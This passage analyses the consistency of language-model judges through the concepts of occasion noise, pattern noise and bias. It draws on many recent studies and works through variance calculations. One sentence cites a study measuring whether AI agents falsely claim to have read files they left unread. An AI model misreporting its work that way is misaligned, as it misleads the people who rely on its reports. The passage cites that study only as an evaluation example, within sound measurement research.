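Most repeated-run studies concern models that grade text. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models make the same judgments three times with sampling switched on. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When the models decided whether a summary contradicted its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen3. When they chose the better of two conversations, alpha was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 respectively, and even Qwen3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

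Different people judging those conversations agreed with each other at 0.478. That figure also reflects level noise and stable pattern noise, so it isn't a human counterpart to the models' scores. No one in the dataset judged the same conversation twice, and Haldar and Hockenmaier call for researchers to collect repeat judgments.

Judgments still vary between runs at temperature zero, but how much depends heavily on the model. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four models compare chatbots' answers with a fixed reference answer ten times. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, two runs disagreed 0.13% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 reached 9.7% on another benchmark. The true rates may be higher, because Ayyagari didn't prevent the service from reusing stored replies.

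A disagreement rate converts easily into a variance. If a model gives one of two verdicts with probability *p*, two independent runs disagree with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

which is twice the variance of a verdict scored 0 or 1. Ignoring ties, Gemini's 4.9% therefore corresponds to an occasion noise² of about 0.025.

Newer models do better on some tasks, but the improvement is far from uniform. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) had models find the point at which an AI agent went wrong. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used models to grade research papers written by AI agents. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had a model decide whether an agent that had left files unread admitted it, didn't mention it or claimed to have read them.

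| Judge | Task | Runs per case | Cases with the same result every time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | Finding an agent's error | 3 | 90% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Finding an agent's error | 3 | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | Finding an agent's error | 3 | 50% |
| o3 | Finding an agent's error | 3 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Grading research papers | 4 | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Grading research papers | 4 | 57.7% |
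| Claude Opus 4.8 | Classifying agents' claims | 8 | 91.1% |

The rows for different tasks aren't directly comparable, because the error-finding results cover only 20 cases and a model's answers are more likely to differ at least once over more runs. Within the error-finding task, OpenAI's newer large models were more consistent than its older ones. Inconsistent answers were often far apart. GPT-5.5 gave the same location every time in 10 of the 20 cases, and the count was still 10 when locations within three positions of each other were treated as the same. When its answer changed, it usually moved to a different part of the record, as one would expect if an early token had changed the course of the reasoning.

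Low temperature doesn't guarantee consistency in current models either. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models answered survey questions in the role of particular people, ten times each at temperature 0.2. On one question, alpha was 0.97 for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash but 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini.

### Contradictions gather on close calls

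Random numbers and server traffic have nothing to do with the merits of a case, so the premise that the cause is irrelevant holds. But the case affects whether they change the verdict. In Ayyagari's test, Gemini's verdict varied between runs on only 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those, about two in every five pairs of runs gave different verdicts.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports results for Jev, a model that gives the probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five passes through a set of chemistry answers, Jev changed its verdict at least once on about 3% of the items. Each of those items had an average probability within 0.1 of 0.5.

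A question that is a close call for one model may be easy for another. In the appeals study, all three models gave conflicting answers across runs on 24 of the 500 questions. If each model's instability were independent of the others', this would have happened on about 11 or 12. The excess suggests that some questions are harder for all the models, but the correlations between their stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18.

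### A test with the pass mark fixed in advance

Zhu and Zhang (*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, 2026) wanted to use a model from Alibaba's Qwen family to judge partly finished solutions to arithmetic problems. They first required the model to pass consistency tests, with thresholds published in advance, but it failed.

In one test at temperature zero, the model estimated the probability that each of four solutions was correct, then did so again later. The estimates changed by a median of 0.007, well within the permitted 0.03. The order of the solutions was much less stable. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.400, below the threshold of 0.90. A correlation of 1 would mean the order was the same.

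The low correlation reflects the problems more than the model. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, so there was little to rank. The smallest gap between two estimates was typically less than a billionth, so a tiny change could reverse the order. Zhu and Zhang simulated averaging up to 500 answers per estimate, which would have taken 748,000 calls. The rankings never passed, because averaging can't reliably order tied solutions.

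The second test comes closer to a human noise audit. The model ranked ten solutions in each of 100 requests, then received the same requests again at least 24 hours later. It returned the identical ranking 78 times, short of the required 99. Swapping any two neighbours is enough to change a ranking, but the top choice stayed the same 95 times, and 98.6% of all pairs kept their order.

Zhu and Zhang first called this "overnight drift", but a further experiment ruled that out. They sent the same requests five times a day on two days. Median agreement was 80.5% between rounds on the same day and 80.0% between rounds on different days. A repeat over five days gave 81.5% and 81.0%, respectively. Models from four providers had same-day medians between 74% and 88%, and waiting a day made little difference for any of them.

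### Mood, memory and random numbers

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein attribute human occasion noise to conditions such as mood, fatigue, the weather and the order of cases. They also suspect that some of it comes from moment-to-moment variation in how the brain works, with no outside trigger. This variation is the closest human counterpart to a model's random draws. The other conditions have no clear equivalent when a model receives each case in a separate call, because nothing carries over between calls.

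When a person has a bad morning, it affects every case they hear before lunch. If separate calls to a model shared a similar effect, rounds sent on the same day should agree more than rounds sent on different days. In Zhu and Zhang's experiment, they agreed only slightly more. This doesn't settle the question, though, because rankings stay the same when a judge marks every solution down by the same amount.

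One lower score isn't enough to show that a model judged more harshly that night. *Interrupting the Loop* (2026) mentions a passage that Claude Opus 5 scored 5.24 one night and 4.48 the next. The median spread among five scores of one passage was 0.71, so a difference of 0.76 is unremarkable. To detect a harsh night, someone would have to check whether the scores of many passages fell together.

Memory makes a larger practical difference. If the errors in repeated judgments have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging *m* of them leaves

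$$\text{occasion noise}^2 \times \frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}$$

Averaging ten judgments leaves a tenth of the variance if they are independent ($\rho = 0$), and 55% if their correlation is 0.5. Memory raises the correlation in people, which is one reason asking someone again straight away helps so little. Separate model calls can be close to independent if the service computes a new reply each time. A stored copy has a correlation of 1 with the original and adds no information.

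An operator can therefore repeat a model's judgment as often as the budget allows. Zhu and Zhang estimated the benefit by simulation, using the disagreement they had measured. Two single rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Two rankings that each combined three runs would agree 94% of the time, and two that each combined five would agree 98% of the time. Averaging more runs brings the result closer to the configuration's usual answer, which may be wrong.

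### Whether greedy decoding removes the noise

Besides averaging, operators often try to avoid the variation by setting the temperature to zero. In the free-speech example, the model then always starts with the most likely opening, the state's interest, and goes on to find for the first party. The variance between runs is zero, but 58% of sampled runs found for the second party, so the model now always gives the verdict that was less common under sampling.

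Greedy decoding is close to freezing one draw, but it uses no random numbers, whereas freezing a draw would mean reusing the same ones. The path it takes may also be unusual among sampled paths. The comparison does hold for the accuracy of the judgments, as Haldar and Hockenmaier's results for detecting contradictory summaries show.

| Judge | One sampled run, on average | Majority of three runs | No sampling |
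| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling hurts performance. Greedy decoding scores 0.2 to 0.7 points lower than a single sampled run, which is no more than the usual variation between runs. The loss is clearer relative to the majority vote, because greedy decoding is only about as accurate as one run and misses the improvement from combining several.

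The greedy answer can also depend on details that have nothing to do with the case. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) ran six small models in two common 16-bit number formats on identical hardware. The two formats produced different text for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. Sometimes the answer changes along with the text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Across these combinations, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points. A more precise number format removed almost all of this variation.

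Greedy decoding hides the effect of arbitrary conditions by holding them fixed, as a court would if it heard every case on a Tuesday morning. The verdicts might become more consistent without moving closer to the judge's average over the whole week. Similarly, repeating a greedy run won't reveal how far the model's answer is from its own average, because the error is the same each time.

Customers can't fully control the variation, because they sometimes can't change the temperature. It was fixed at 1 for o1, and Zhu and Zhang found a provider that accepted only 0.6. A model run at a low temperature also isn't always more consistent than another model run at a higher one. GPT-4o at temperature zero gave conflicting answers on 43% of the full set of appeals questions, while o1 did so on 28% of a sample of 50.

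Running the model on one's own server helps, but the result still needs checking. Zhu and Zhang ran theirs with software designed to make answers independent of batch size. Valid rankings agreed 98.7% of the time when the server was quiet and 89% when it was handling eight other streams of requests. Thinking Machines had achieved perfect agreement with the same general method, so the outcome seems to depend on the model, software and load.

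### Earlier conversation

Suppose a teacher pastes thirty essays into one conversation with a language model and asks for a grade after each. When the model grades the twentieth essay, the previous nineteen essays and their grades are in its context and can affect the probabilities of the next grade. Here the model has something like a memory, so the order of the essays could affect their grades, as it does for people.

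Whether a resulting difference is occasion noise depends on what counts as the case. If the case is everything the model receives, two different conversations are two different cases, and the difference should be grouped with the effects of changed wording. If the case is only the essay, the neighbouring essays are an irrelevant condition, and the difference is occasion noise. The second definition suits a school better, because a pupil's grade shouldn't depend on whose essays were graded earlier.

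Repeating the whole conversation with the essays in the same order wouldn't reveal the problem, because each essay's neighbours would influence its grade in the same way each time. The teacher would have to shuffle the essays and grade them again. A simple remedy, unavailable to human markers, is to start a new conversation for each essay.

### Silent updates

If a provider silently changes the model behind a name, repeated runs no longer come from the same judge, and the customer may be unable to tell. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested whether models reject mechanics problems that have no possible solution. A result for Claude Opus 5 shifted when they repeated the test with the same prompt and model identifier. They couldn't determine whether the provider had changed something or the result had varied by chance.

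Some providers attach a code to each reply that is supposed to identify the system behind it. In Zhu and Zhang's tests, these codes did little to predict whether replies would agree. OpenAI's code took 19 different values in one day, and replies with the same code agreed slightly less often than replies with different codes (85.4% against 88.4%). DeepSeek's code never changed, yet the rankings in its replies agreed only 88% of the time.

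A better test compares the distribution of answers before and after the suspected change, but it needs many runs. Suppose an update raises a model's chance of choosing the first party from 60% to 75%. With 20 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 15 points, as large as the change. With 200 runs of each, it is under 5 points, and the test would normally detect the change. If the distribution has changed, treating the old and new versions as one judge would count a lasting difference between them as occasion noise.

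### The statistical match and the causal difference

When the configuration is fixed and each case is run in a separate call, run-to-run variance fits the statistical definition of occasion noise and belongs in the occasion residual $e_{ijk}$. The formulas for estimating this variance and predicting the benefit of averaging apply regardless of what caused the differences between runs. They suit models particularly well because repeated runs are easy to collect and can be nearly independent.

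The causes have much less in common. Human occasion noise includes a shift that carries across a person's judgments on a bad day ($d_{ik}$ above) and variation specific to each judgment ($r_{ijk}$). Separate calls to an unchanged model share no mood or fatigue, so nearly all of their variation should fall into $r_{ijk}$. An auditor is therefore much less likely to mistake a temporary shift for general severity in a model than in a person.

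A court that finds its magistrates harsher when tired can reduce occasion noise by changing their hours. Language models don't get tired, but their operators can reduce it by combining runs or changing the sampling settings.

Repeated runs of a model can also be used to estimate how likely it is to give a particular answer, which repeated human judgments mostly can't. If a model sampled at its normal temperature finds for one party in 14 of 20 separate runs, its probability of doing so is roughly 70%, though 20 runs is a small sample. At temperature zero the count depends on rounding and server traffic, so it doesn't estimate that probability. A person's second answer is harder to interpret, because it may reflect a close call, a different mood or a memory of the first answer.

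## Prompt sensitivity as pattern noise

Repeating an identical prompt shows how much a configuration's judgments vary from run to run. Rewording the prompt can produce a different kind of variation. If a teacher asks a model first to "rate" some essays and later to "give a mark" to each, some marks may rise, some may fall and most may stay the same. Prompt sensitivity is called pattern noise because handing the essays to a colleague could change the marks in much the same way.

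Treating prompt sensitivity as pattern noise assumes four things. First, both wordings set the same task. Second, the new wording affects some cases more than others, since an equal change on every case would be a difference in level. Third, the change recurs whenever the wording is reused, since otherwise it is only run-to-run variance. Fourth, the wording is part of the judge, as a human judge's habits are, rather than part of the circumstances in which the judge works.

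### How a new wording changes the marks

Suppose a model marks four essays under two wordings. Each mark below is the model's average over many runs, so chance plays no part.

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording A | 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Wording B | 8 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

The prompt main effect is the difference between the average marks under the two wordings. The averages are 6 for wording A and 8 for wording B, each 1 away from the grand mean of 7, so the main effect contributes a variance of 1. If this were the only effect of changing the wording, B would add 2 to every mark.

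In fact, wording B adds 4 to essays 1 and 3 and nothing to the others. Every mark therefore differs by 1 from what the averages predict. These differences are the prompt-by-case interaction, and their squares average 1. Essay 1 ranks below essay 2 under wording A and above it under wording B, which a uniform shift could not cause. Kishore describes the main effect as a prompt's severity and the interaction as the extent to which prompts reorder the cases. The variances of the main effect and the interaction add up to 2.

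The same wording can also raise one model's scores and lower another's. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, had four openly available models score texts in 27 languages from 1 to 5. They kept the scoring criteria the same and tried nine prompting strategies, such as adding examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning. The choice of strategy alone accounted for 1.2% of the variance in scores, while the interaction between model and strategy accounted for 5.6%. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised the average score from Google's Gemma 3 by 0.83 and lowered the average from Cohere's Aya Expanse by 0.32.

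Part of this interaction comes from Gemma's response to the plain baseline prompt, under which it gave far lower scores than the other models (2.29 on question answering, for instance). Its scores were ordinary under the other strategies, so much of the 0.83 may be a recovery from a prompt that suited it badly. Even so, knowing that a wording makes one model lenient is little help in predicting its effect on another. Across strategies, the average scores of the two Qwen models correlated at 0.82, but Gemma's correlations with the other three models were all close to zero.

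### Another judge, or the same judge on another day

Messing instead treats the prompt's wording as an irrelevant circumstance, like the time of day when a magistrate rules, and classifies the variation it causes as occasion noise. Whether the prompt says "rate" or "give a mark" has nothing to do with the essay, and the model's parameters are the same both times.

Occasion noise is part of pattern noise, so the dispute is about whether the effects of wording are stable or temporary. If wordings are occasions, the main effect of wording is also classified differently. Wording B's extra 2 marks would then be similar to the effect of a magistrate being harsher on a particular day, rather than level noise.

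Whether a wording's effect is stable pattern noise or occasion noise depends on whether an organisation keeps the same wording for each judge or changes it between judgments. One argument for calling the effect stable is that a wording, unlike a mood, can be used again. If someone sends wording B to the same model next year, essay 1 should again average 8. But a repeatable effect can still be occasion noise. If a magistrate gives longer sentences whenever it rains, the effect of rain is lasting, but changes in the weather make the sentences vary between occasions.

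Suppose a school uses wordings A and B equally often. The table classifies the variance of 2 under three arrangements. The last column gives the noise² left after a teacher averages four marks for the same essay under that arrangement.

| Arrangement | Level noise² | Stable pattern noise² | Occasion noise² | After averaging four marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teachers phrase each request afresh, so either wording may come up | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
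| Two departments each have a fixed template | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The whole school uses wording A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first arrangement, the judge is the model, and the wording is a temporary circumstance. In the second, each department's configuration is a judge with its own severity and its own pattern, so a teacher can't reduce the noise by asking the same department again and has to borrow the other department's template. In the third, wording A still affects every mark, but its effects no longer count as noise because all the marks share them.

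Real use often mixes fixed and changing prompts. A teacher may write one request and paste it above thirty essays, so that prompt's main effect raises or lowers the scores of the whole batch. Writing a new prompt for each batch can thus bring back the shared shifts that separate calls otherwise lack. Habits matter too, since someone who always writes very short requests is much like a department with a fixed template. To separate the stable part of the prompt's effect from the temporary part, an auditor needs a record of who wrote each prompt as well as the verdicts.

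### Separating wording from chance

To show that wording has an effect, a researcher has to rule out ordinary variation between runs. *JudgeSense* (2026) gives model judges 880 items from four evaluation tasks, each under two differently worded instructions, and reports how often the two decisions match. It notes that a judge's decisions also vary when the prompt is identical, so the raw mismatch rate includes both the effect of wording and variation between runs.

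Repeated runs can separate them. Suppose a model answers yes with probability $p_A$ under one wording and $p_B$ under another. One run of each will disagree with probability

$$p_A(1-p_B)+p_B(1-p_A) = \left[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\right] + (p_A-p_B)^2$$

The part in square brackets is the rate at which two runs of the same wording disagree, averaged over the two wordings. The squared difference is the extra disagreement from changing the wording. If verdicts disagree 12% of the time across wordings and 8% of the time between repeats, the change of wording adds only 4 percentage points. Those 4 points correspond to a typical shift of 0.2 in the probability of a yes, because 0.2² is 0.04.

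*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides data for this comparison. Three models had to choose the right software function for each of 150 requests and fill in its details correctly. The researchers made four small changes to the requests, such as removing extra spaces or adding a general instruction to use the available tools, and ran each version five times at temperature zero. The percentages below follow from their published correlations and standard deviations.

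| Model | Disagreement between two runs of one wording | Disagreement between two wordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.1% | 0.9% to 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | about 1.2% | 2.7% to 4.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | about 1.0% | 0.3% to 1.7% |

Wording clearly matters for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini. For Llama 3.3 70B, most of the disagreement could come from variation between runs. Chen and colleagues report that the effect of wording is 11 to 58 times larger than the effect of rerunning, but they compare the spread of single results with the spread of averages over 150 tasks, which is naturally much smaller.

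Changing the wording mostly affected which tasks the models got right, not how many. When two of the wordings were compared for Llama 3.3 70B, 7 of 750 paired results were right only with the first and 6 only with the second. Average accuracy was about 82% with both. For the other two models, average accuracy also changed by no more than 2 points.

The three open models that served as judges in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* used greedy decoding, which also excludes sampling. They decided whether each of 3,822 answers pointed to one of two people or to neither. The answers were to questions that invited a stereotype, such as which of two employees lacked stamina. Typos in roughly a quarter of the words changed 10.7% of Llama's verdicts, 4.0% of Qwen3's and 1.2% of Gemma's.

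However, greedy decoding can exaggerate the effect of a small change. If a typo lowers the probability of a verdict from 51% to 49%, the greedy verdict flips even though the model's probabilities have barely changed. The typo then works much like a new random draw, so flips of this kind should go in both directions about equally often. But Llama switched from "neither" to one of the two people 240 times, and in the other direction only twice. For GPT-5.4 the counts were 30 and 24, a difference that chance could easily produce.

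Most of the variance between the clean and misspelled versions is interaction, even though Llama's flips were so one-sided that they look like a change in level. If "neither" is scored as 0 and either person as 1, the typos raised Llama's average by about 6 percentage points, which accounts for only about 6% of that variance. The other 94% arises because the typos changed the verdict on some answers but not on most. A prompt can't shift every verdict slightly on a yes/no scale, so even an effect in one direction appears mainly as interaction.

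The typos in this study were in the answers being judged, not in the instructions. In practice, a text usually exists with only one spelling, which affects every judgment of it. Rewording the instructions wouldn't reveal the resulting error.

### How much of the variance comes from the prompt

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured prompt sensitivity in GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, three Llama models and three Qwen models. The models answered questions from six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects. Here, each question is a case and each model is a judge.

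The researchers altered the questions in 15 ways. Some introduced typos, dropped small words, split or merged words, or added extra spaces. Others put spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt. A third group added a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase. For the rest, GPT-4o paraphrased the questions, changing the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both.

Let *Y* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *D* the question and *P* the version of the prompt. Then

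$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}_D\left(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\right) + \mathbb{E}_D\left[\text{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\right]$$

The item term is the variance, across questions, of how often the model answers each question correctly over all its versions. The prompt term is how much the result varies between versions of the same question, averaged over all questions. The brittleness score is the prompt term's share of the total.

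For example, suppose a model answers one question correctly in every version and another in half of them. The accuracy rates are 1 and 0.5, with a variance of 0.0625. The variance between versions is 0 for the first question and 0.25 for the second, which averages 0.125. The total variance is 0.1875, so the brittleness score is 0.125/0.1875, or two-thirds.

The prompt term accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open models and more than 25% in the two commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues point out that these shares are upper bounds, because they ran each version only once. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 80% of runs, however the question is worded. A single run of each version will give a mixture of right and wrong answers, with a variance of about 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The formula attributes all of this variance to the prompt, even though the wording has no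 effect. With several runs per version, they could have estimated the variation between runs and subtracted it. Running Claude at temperature zero should have reduced the problem but not removed it.

The upper bound applies only to whether the model's answers are correct. *Y* stays at 0 even when the model changes from one wrong option to another.

The formula also combines the prompt's main effect, which shifts accuracy on all questions alike, with its interaction with the question, but the published averages allow a rough separation. Across the original and the 15 altered versions, Claude's average accuracy ranged from 72% to 80%, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is a variance of 0.0004 out of a total of roughly 0.17. The main effect therefore accounts for well under 1% of the variance, while the whole prompt term accounts for more than 25%. Nearly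 all of the prompt term must be either interaction with particular questions or variation between runs. Even for Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy fell from 43% to 22% when quotation marks surrounded the prompt, the main effect accounts for only about 2% of the variance.

By this measure, prompt sensitivity behaves mostly like pattern noise. The small main effect still affects a test's total score, because averaging over more questions doesn't remove it. A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of comparisons.

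Other studies find that prompts matter less. The interaction between wording and case accounted for only about 4% of the variance in Messing's safety data. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compares three families of prompts, including one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and finds that their effects, including interactions with the model, are small compared with other sources of variance. The studies probably differ partly because they reworded prompts to different degrees and in different ways. Messing required every variant to keep the same criteria, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method, while many of the *Brittlebench* alterations damaged the text.

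### Ten prompts about a plastic bottle

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to suggest uses for a plastic bottle. They wrote ten prompts and ran each one 100 times on each model, for a total of 12,000 runs. An automatic scorer rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured fluency by counting the ideas.

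| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 12.07% | about 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 10.56% | 33.70% |

Repeated runs let the study separate sampling variation from the effect of the prompt, which isn't possible with the *Brittlebench* data. But every prompt asks about uses for a bottle, so the study can't measure a prompt-by-case interaction. A prompt that produces original uses for bottles but dull ones for bricks would look like a generally good prompt. The 36.43% therefore combines any general effect of the prompt with effects specific to bottles.

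The ten prompts differed in more than wording. Five were the baseline and what Haase and colleagues call minor variations. The other five used different strategies, such as giving the model an example.

| Prompt | Average originality |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 3.49 |
| Baseline with spelling errors | 3.48 |
| Different formatting | 3.51 |
| Different order | 3.59 |
| Different phrasing | 3.63 |
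| Avoid generic ideas | 3.81 |
| Think across art, survival, science fiction and other fields | 3.88 |
| "You are the most creative person on the planet" | 3.89 |

The prompts with an example and with step-by-step reasoning scored 3.48 and 3.46. The variance among the baseline and its four minor variations is about a seventh of the variance among all ten prompts. Two of the minor variations also added requests that weren't in the baseline, one for ideas that "go beyond typical uses" (different phrasing) and one for "surprising" purposes (different order). These two variations raised originality the most.

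When a prompt tells a model to avoid generic ideas and its ideas become less generic, the change isn't noise, because the user asked for it. Most of the 36.43% therefore measures how well people can steer the models, not how much irrelevant wording changes their output. The effect of a prompt also varies by model. For example, Grok 4.1 ranked first for originality with the creative persona and eleventh with the step-by-step prompt.

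### Where rewording becomes a new task

To measure noise, a researcher has to decide which changes to a prompt leave the task the same. This decision can't depend on whether the verdicts change, because if every wording that altered them counted as a new task, prompt sensitivity would be zero by definition. Kishore therefore recommends fixing the scoring criteria first and having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before testing any model on them. But wordings that are nearly identical hide sensitivity that ordinary users would encounter.

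*Brittlebench* used a simpler test, in which an alteration preserves the task if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to find it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions with typos, missing words, or split or merged words for the paper, and found that only five had lost something essential. In some of these, the alteration had damaged a phrase such as "greater than". The test suits questions with a known answer, but it can't show that two marking instructions call for the same mark on an essay, because nobody can look up the right mark.

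Typos leave the task unchanged as long as the text is legible. They made no difference to originality in the plastic bottle study, but in *Brittlebench* they lowered accuracy by about 4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9 points for GPT-5. *Brittlebench* gave every word a 50% chance of being selected for a typo, which is much worse than most people's typing. People might also make mistakes on such text, and the study has no human results for comparison.

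Reordering the options normally leaves the task unchanged too. A judge that prefers the first of two summaries should still prefer that summary after they are swapped. A question with an option such as "all of the above" is an exception, because moving that option can change its meaning. Judges can be sensitive to order, as Messing's were. This sensitivity produces occasion noise if the order changes at random between judgments, but it can look like a lasting difference between judges if the order depends on the department.

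Only some personas change the task. Adding a persona in *Brittlebench* lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions by about 1 point for Claude and 15 for Llama 3.1 8B. This effect is unwanted, because the correct answers are the same whatever the persona. For an essay marker, "you are an experienced teacher" probably doesn't change the marking standard, but "you are a strict examiner" is an instruction to give lower marks.

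Kishore counts answer format among the irrelevant features that may vary, while Messing keeps it constant. Messing's approach seems safer, because changing the format can alter the substance of an answer. In the plastic bottle study, the share of unique ideas fell by 5.9 percentage points when a formatting instruction banned titles and colons. Researchers can still study format, but they should estimate its effect separately from that of wording.

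Adding a criterion to a prompt changes the task. If a school adds spelling to its marking instructions, badly spelled essays should lose marks and the others shouldn't. In the data, this would look exactly like a prompt-by-case interaction, since the new prompt lowers some marks and leaves others alone. The calculation alone can't show whether the school added a criterion on purpose or the difference came from an accident of phrasing, so someone has to read the prompts.

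### Changed wording and changed facts

A model's answers can also change because the facts of the case have changed. *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, a summary from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, reports that models are much less noisy than people but "react sharply to small changes in situations, often more than humans do". The study it summarises changed the situation itself, so this reaction is different from prompt sensitivity.

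*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) had GPT-4o and two Claude models play sellers in an auction. Before each of 60 rounds, a seller set the lowest price it would accept, from 0 to 100, and the number of bidders varied between one and ten. Repeating the experiment gave almost the same prices, with correlations above 0.99. With one bidder, GPT-4o set an average price of 2 and the Claude models about 15. With four or more bidders, all three models averaged between 20 and 26. People kept raising their price as the number of bidders grew, to nearly 40 with ten bidders.

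GPT-4o reacted strongly to the change from one bidder to four, but beyond four bidders people reacted more than any of the models, so the auction results don't clearly support the summary's comparison. Feng and colleagues also told some of the simulated sellers to seek or avoid risk, and those told to seek risk set higher prices. That instruction changes the seller's aims, so it is more like adding a criterion than paraphrasing the prompt.

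An auction with one bidder and an auction with four are different cases, so a difference between a model's prices for them is case variance, not noise, even if the number of bidders shouldn't affect the price. If every judge makes the same mistake about auctions with many bidders, that mistake is shared case error.

A researcher can separate the effects of wording and facts by varying both. Suppose a bank uses two wordings of the same instructions to ask a model about loan applications that differ only in income. The table shows how often the model approves.

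| | Lower income | Higher income | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording A | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Wording B | 40% | 60% | 50% |

The change in income raises the approval rate by 30 points on average. The change in wording doesn't affect the average approval rate, but it does change the effect of income, which is 40 points under wording A and 20 under wording B. If two branches of the bank each used one of these wordings as a permanent template, they would differ in how heavily they weighed income, much as the federal judges in the sentencing survey differed over how much a criminal record should count.

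## How fixing one model and one prompt turns noise into bias

The bank could end the disagreement between its branches by giving both wording A. Identical applications would then have the same chance of approval at either branch, and an auditor comparing the branches would find no noise between them. But if wording A leads the model to give income too much weight, both branches would make that mistake.

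A component of judgment error counts as noise only while its source varies. Level noise and stable pattern noise require more than one judge, and occasion noise requires changing circumstances. An organisation that stops the variation removes the noise, but the underlying errors may remain as bias.

### Where the error goes

In the two-judge table, judge A answered 4 and 6 on case 1 and 8 and 10 on case 2. Judge B answered 9 and 11 on case 1 and 7 and 9 on case 2. The judges could be two people or two configurations of a language model. Suppose the case averages, 7.5 and 8.5, are the true values.

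If each case goes to A or B at random, the noise² is 4.25. The average judgment of each case is correct, so there is no bias and the MSE is also 4.25.

Now suppose the organisation sends every case to A. Only A's variation between occasions remains, so the noise² falls to 1. But A's errors are −3.5 and −1.5 on case 1 and −0.5 and 1.5 on case 2, so the MSE is

$$\frac{12.25+2.25+0.25+2.25}{4} = 4.25$$

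The total hasn't changed. A's answers average 7 and the true values average 8, so the level noise² of 1 has become a squared overall bias of 1. A's usual answer is 2.5 too low on case 1 and 0.5 too high on case 2. Each of these errors is 1.5 away from the overall bias of −1, so the stable pattern noise² of 2.25 has become error specific to each case. This is shared case error, which nobody can find by comparing judges because only one is left.

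| Arrangement | Overall bias² | Case-specific error² | Noise² | MSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A or B at random | 0 | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| A alone | 1 | 2.25 | 1 | 4.25 |
| Average of one judgment from each | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Averaging works unusually well here because the true values are the averages of these two judges. A's lasting errors are therefore the opposite of B's, so they cancel and leave only half the occasion noise². Two judges drawn at random from a large staff with the same variances would leave about 2.1.

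It is also a coincidence that A alone does as well as random assignment. Suppose the true values were A's usual answers, 5 and 9. A alone would have an MSE of 1 and B alone an MSE of 14. Random assignment would give 7.5 and averaging the two judges' answers would give 3.75, so A alone would do better than either. In general, the MSE under random assignment is the average of the judges' separate MSEs. An organisation that picks one judge at random and keeps that judge can therefore expect the same MSE as under random assignment, and gains only if it can identify a better judge.

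### Fixed and random conditions

Statisticians distinguish fixed conditions from random ones. *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* defines a condition as random if the values in the data represent a wider set that the analyst wants to generalise to. A condition is fixed if the data include every possible value, or if the analyst doesn't want to generalise beyond the values in the data. A team that always uses one model, or always averages the same three, has fixed the model.

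Some researchers treat language models as random and others treat them as fixed. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) used essays by 30 people, marked by two human raters and seven AI raters, and treated the raters as random in order to generalise beyond them. Messing treats prompt wordings as random but models as fixed, and also treats temperature as fixed, like the dose of a drug.

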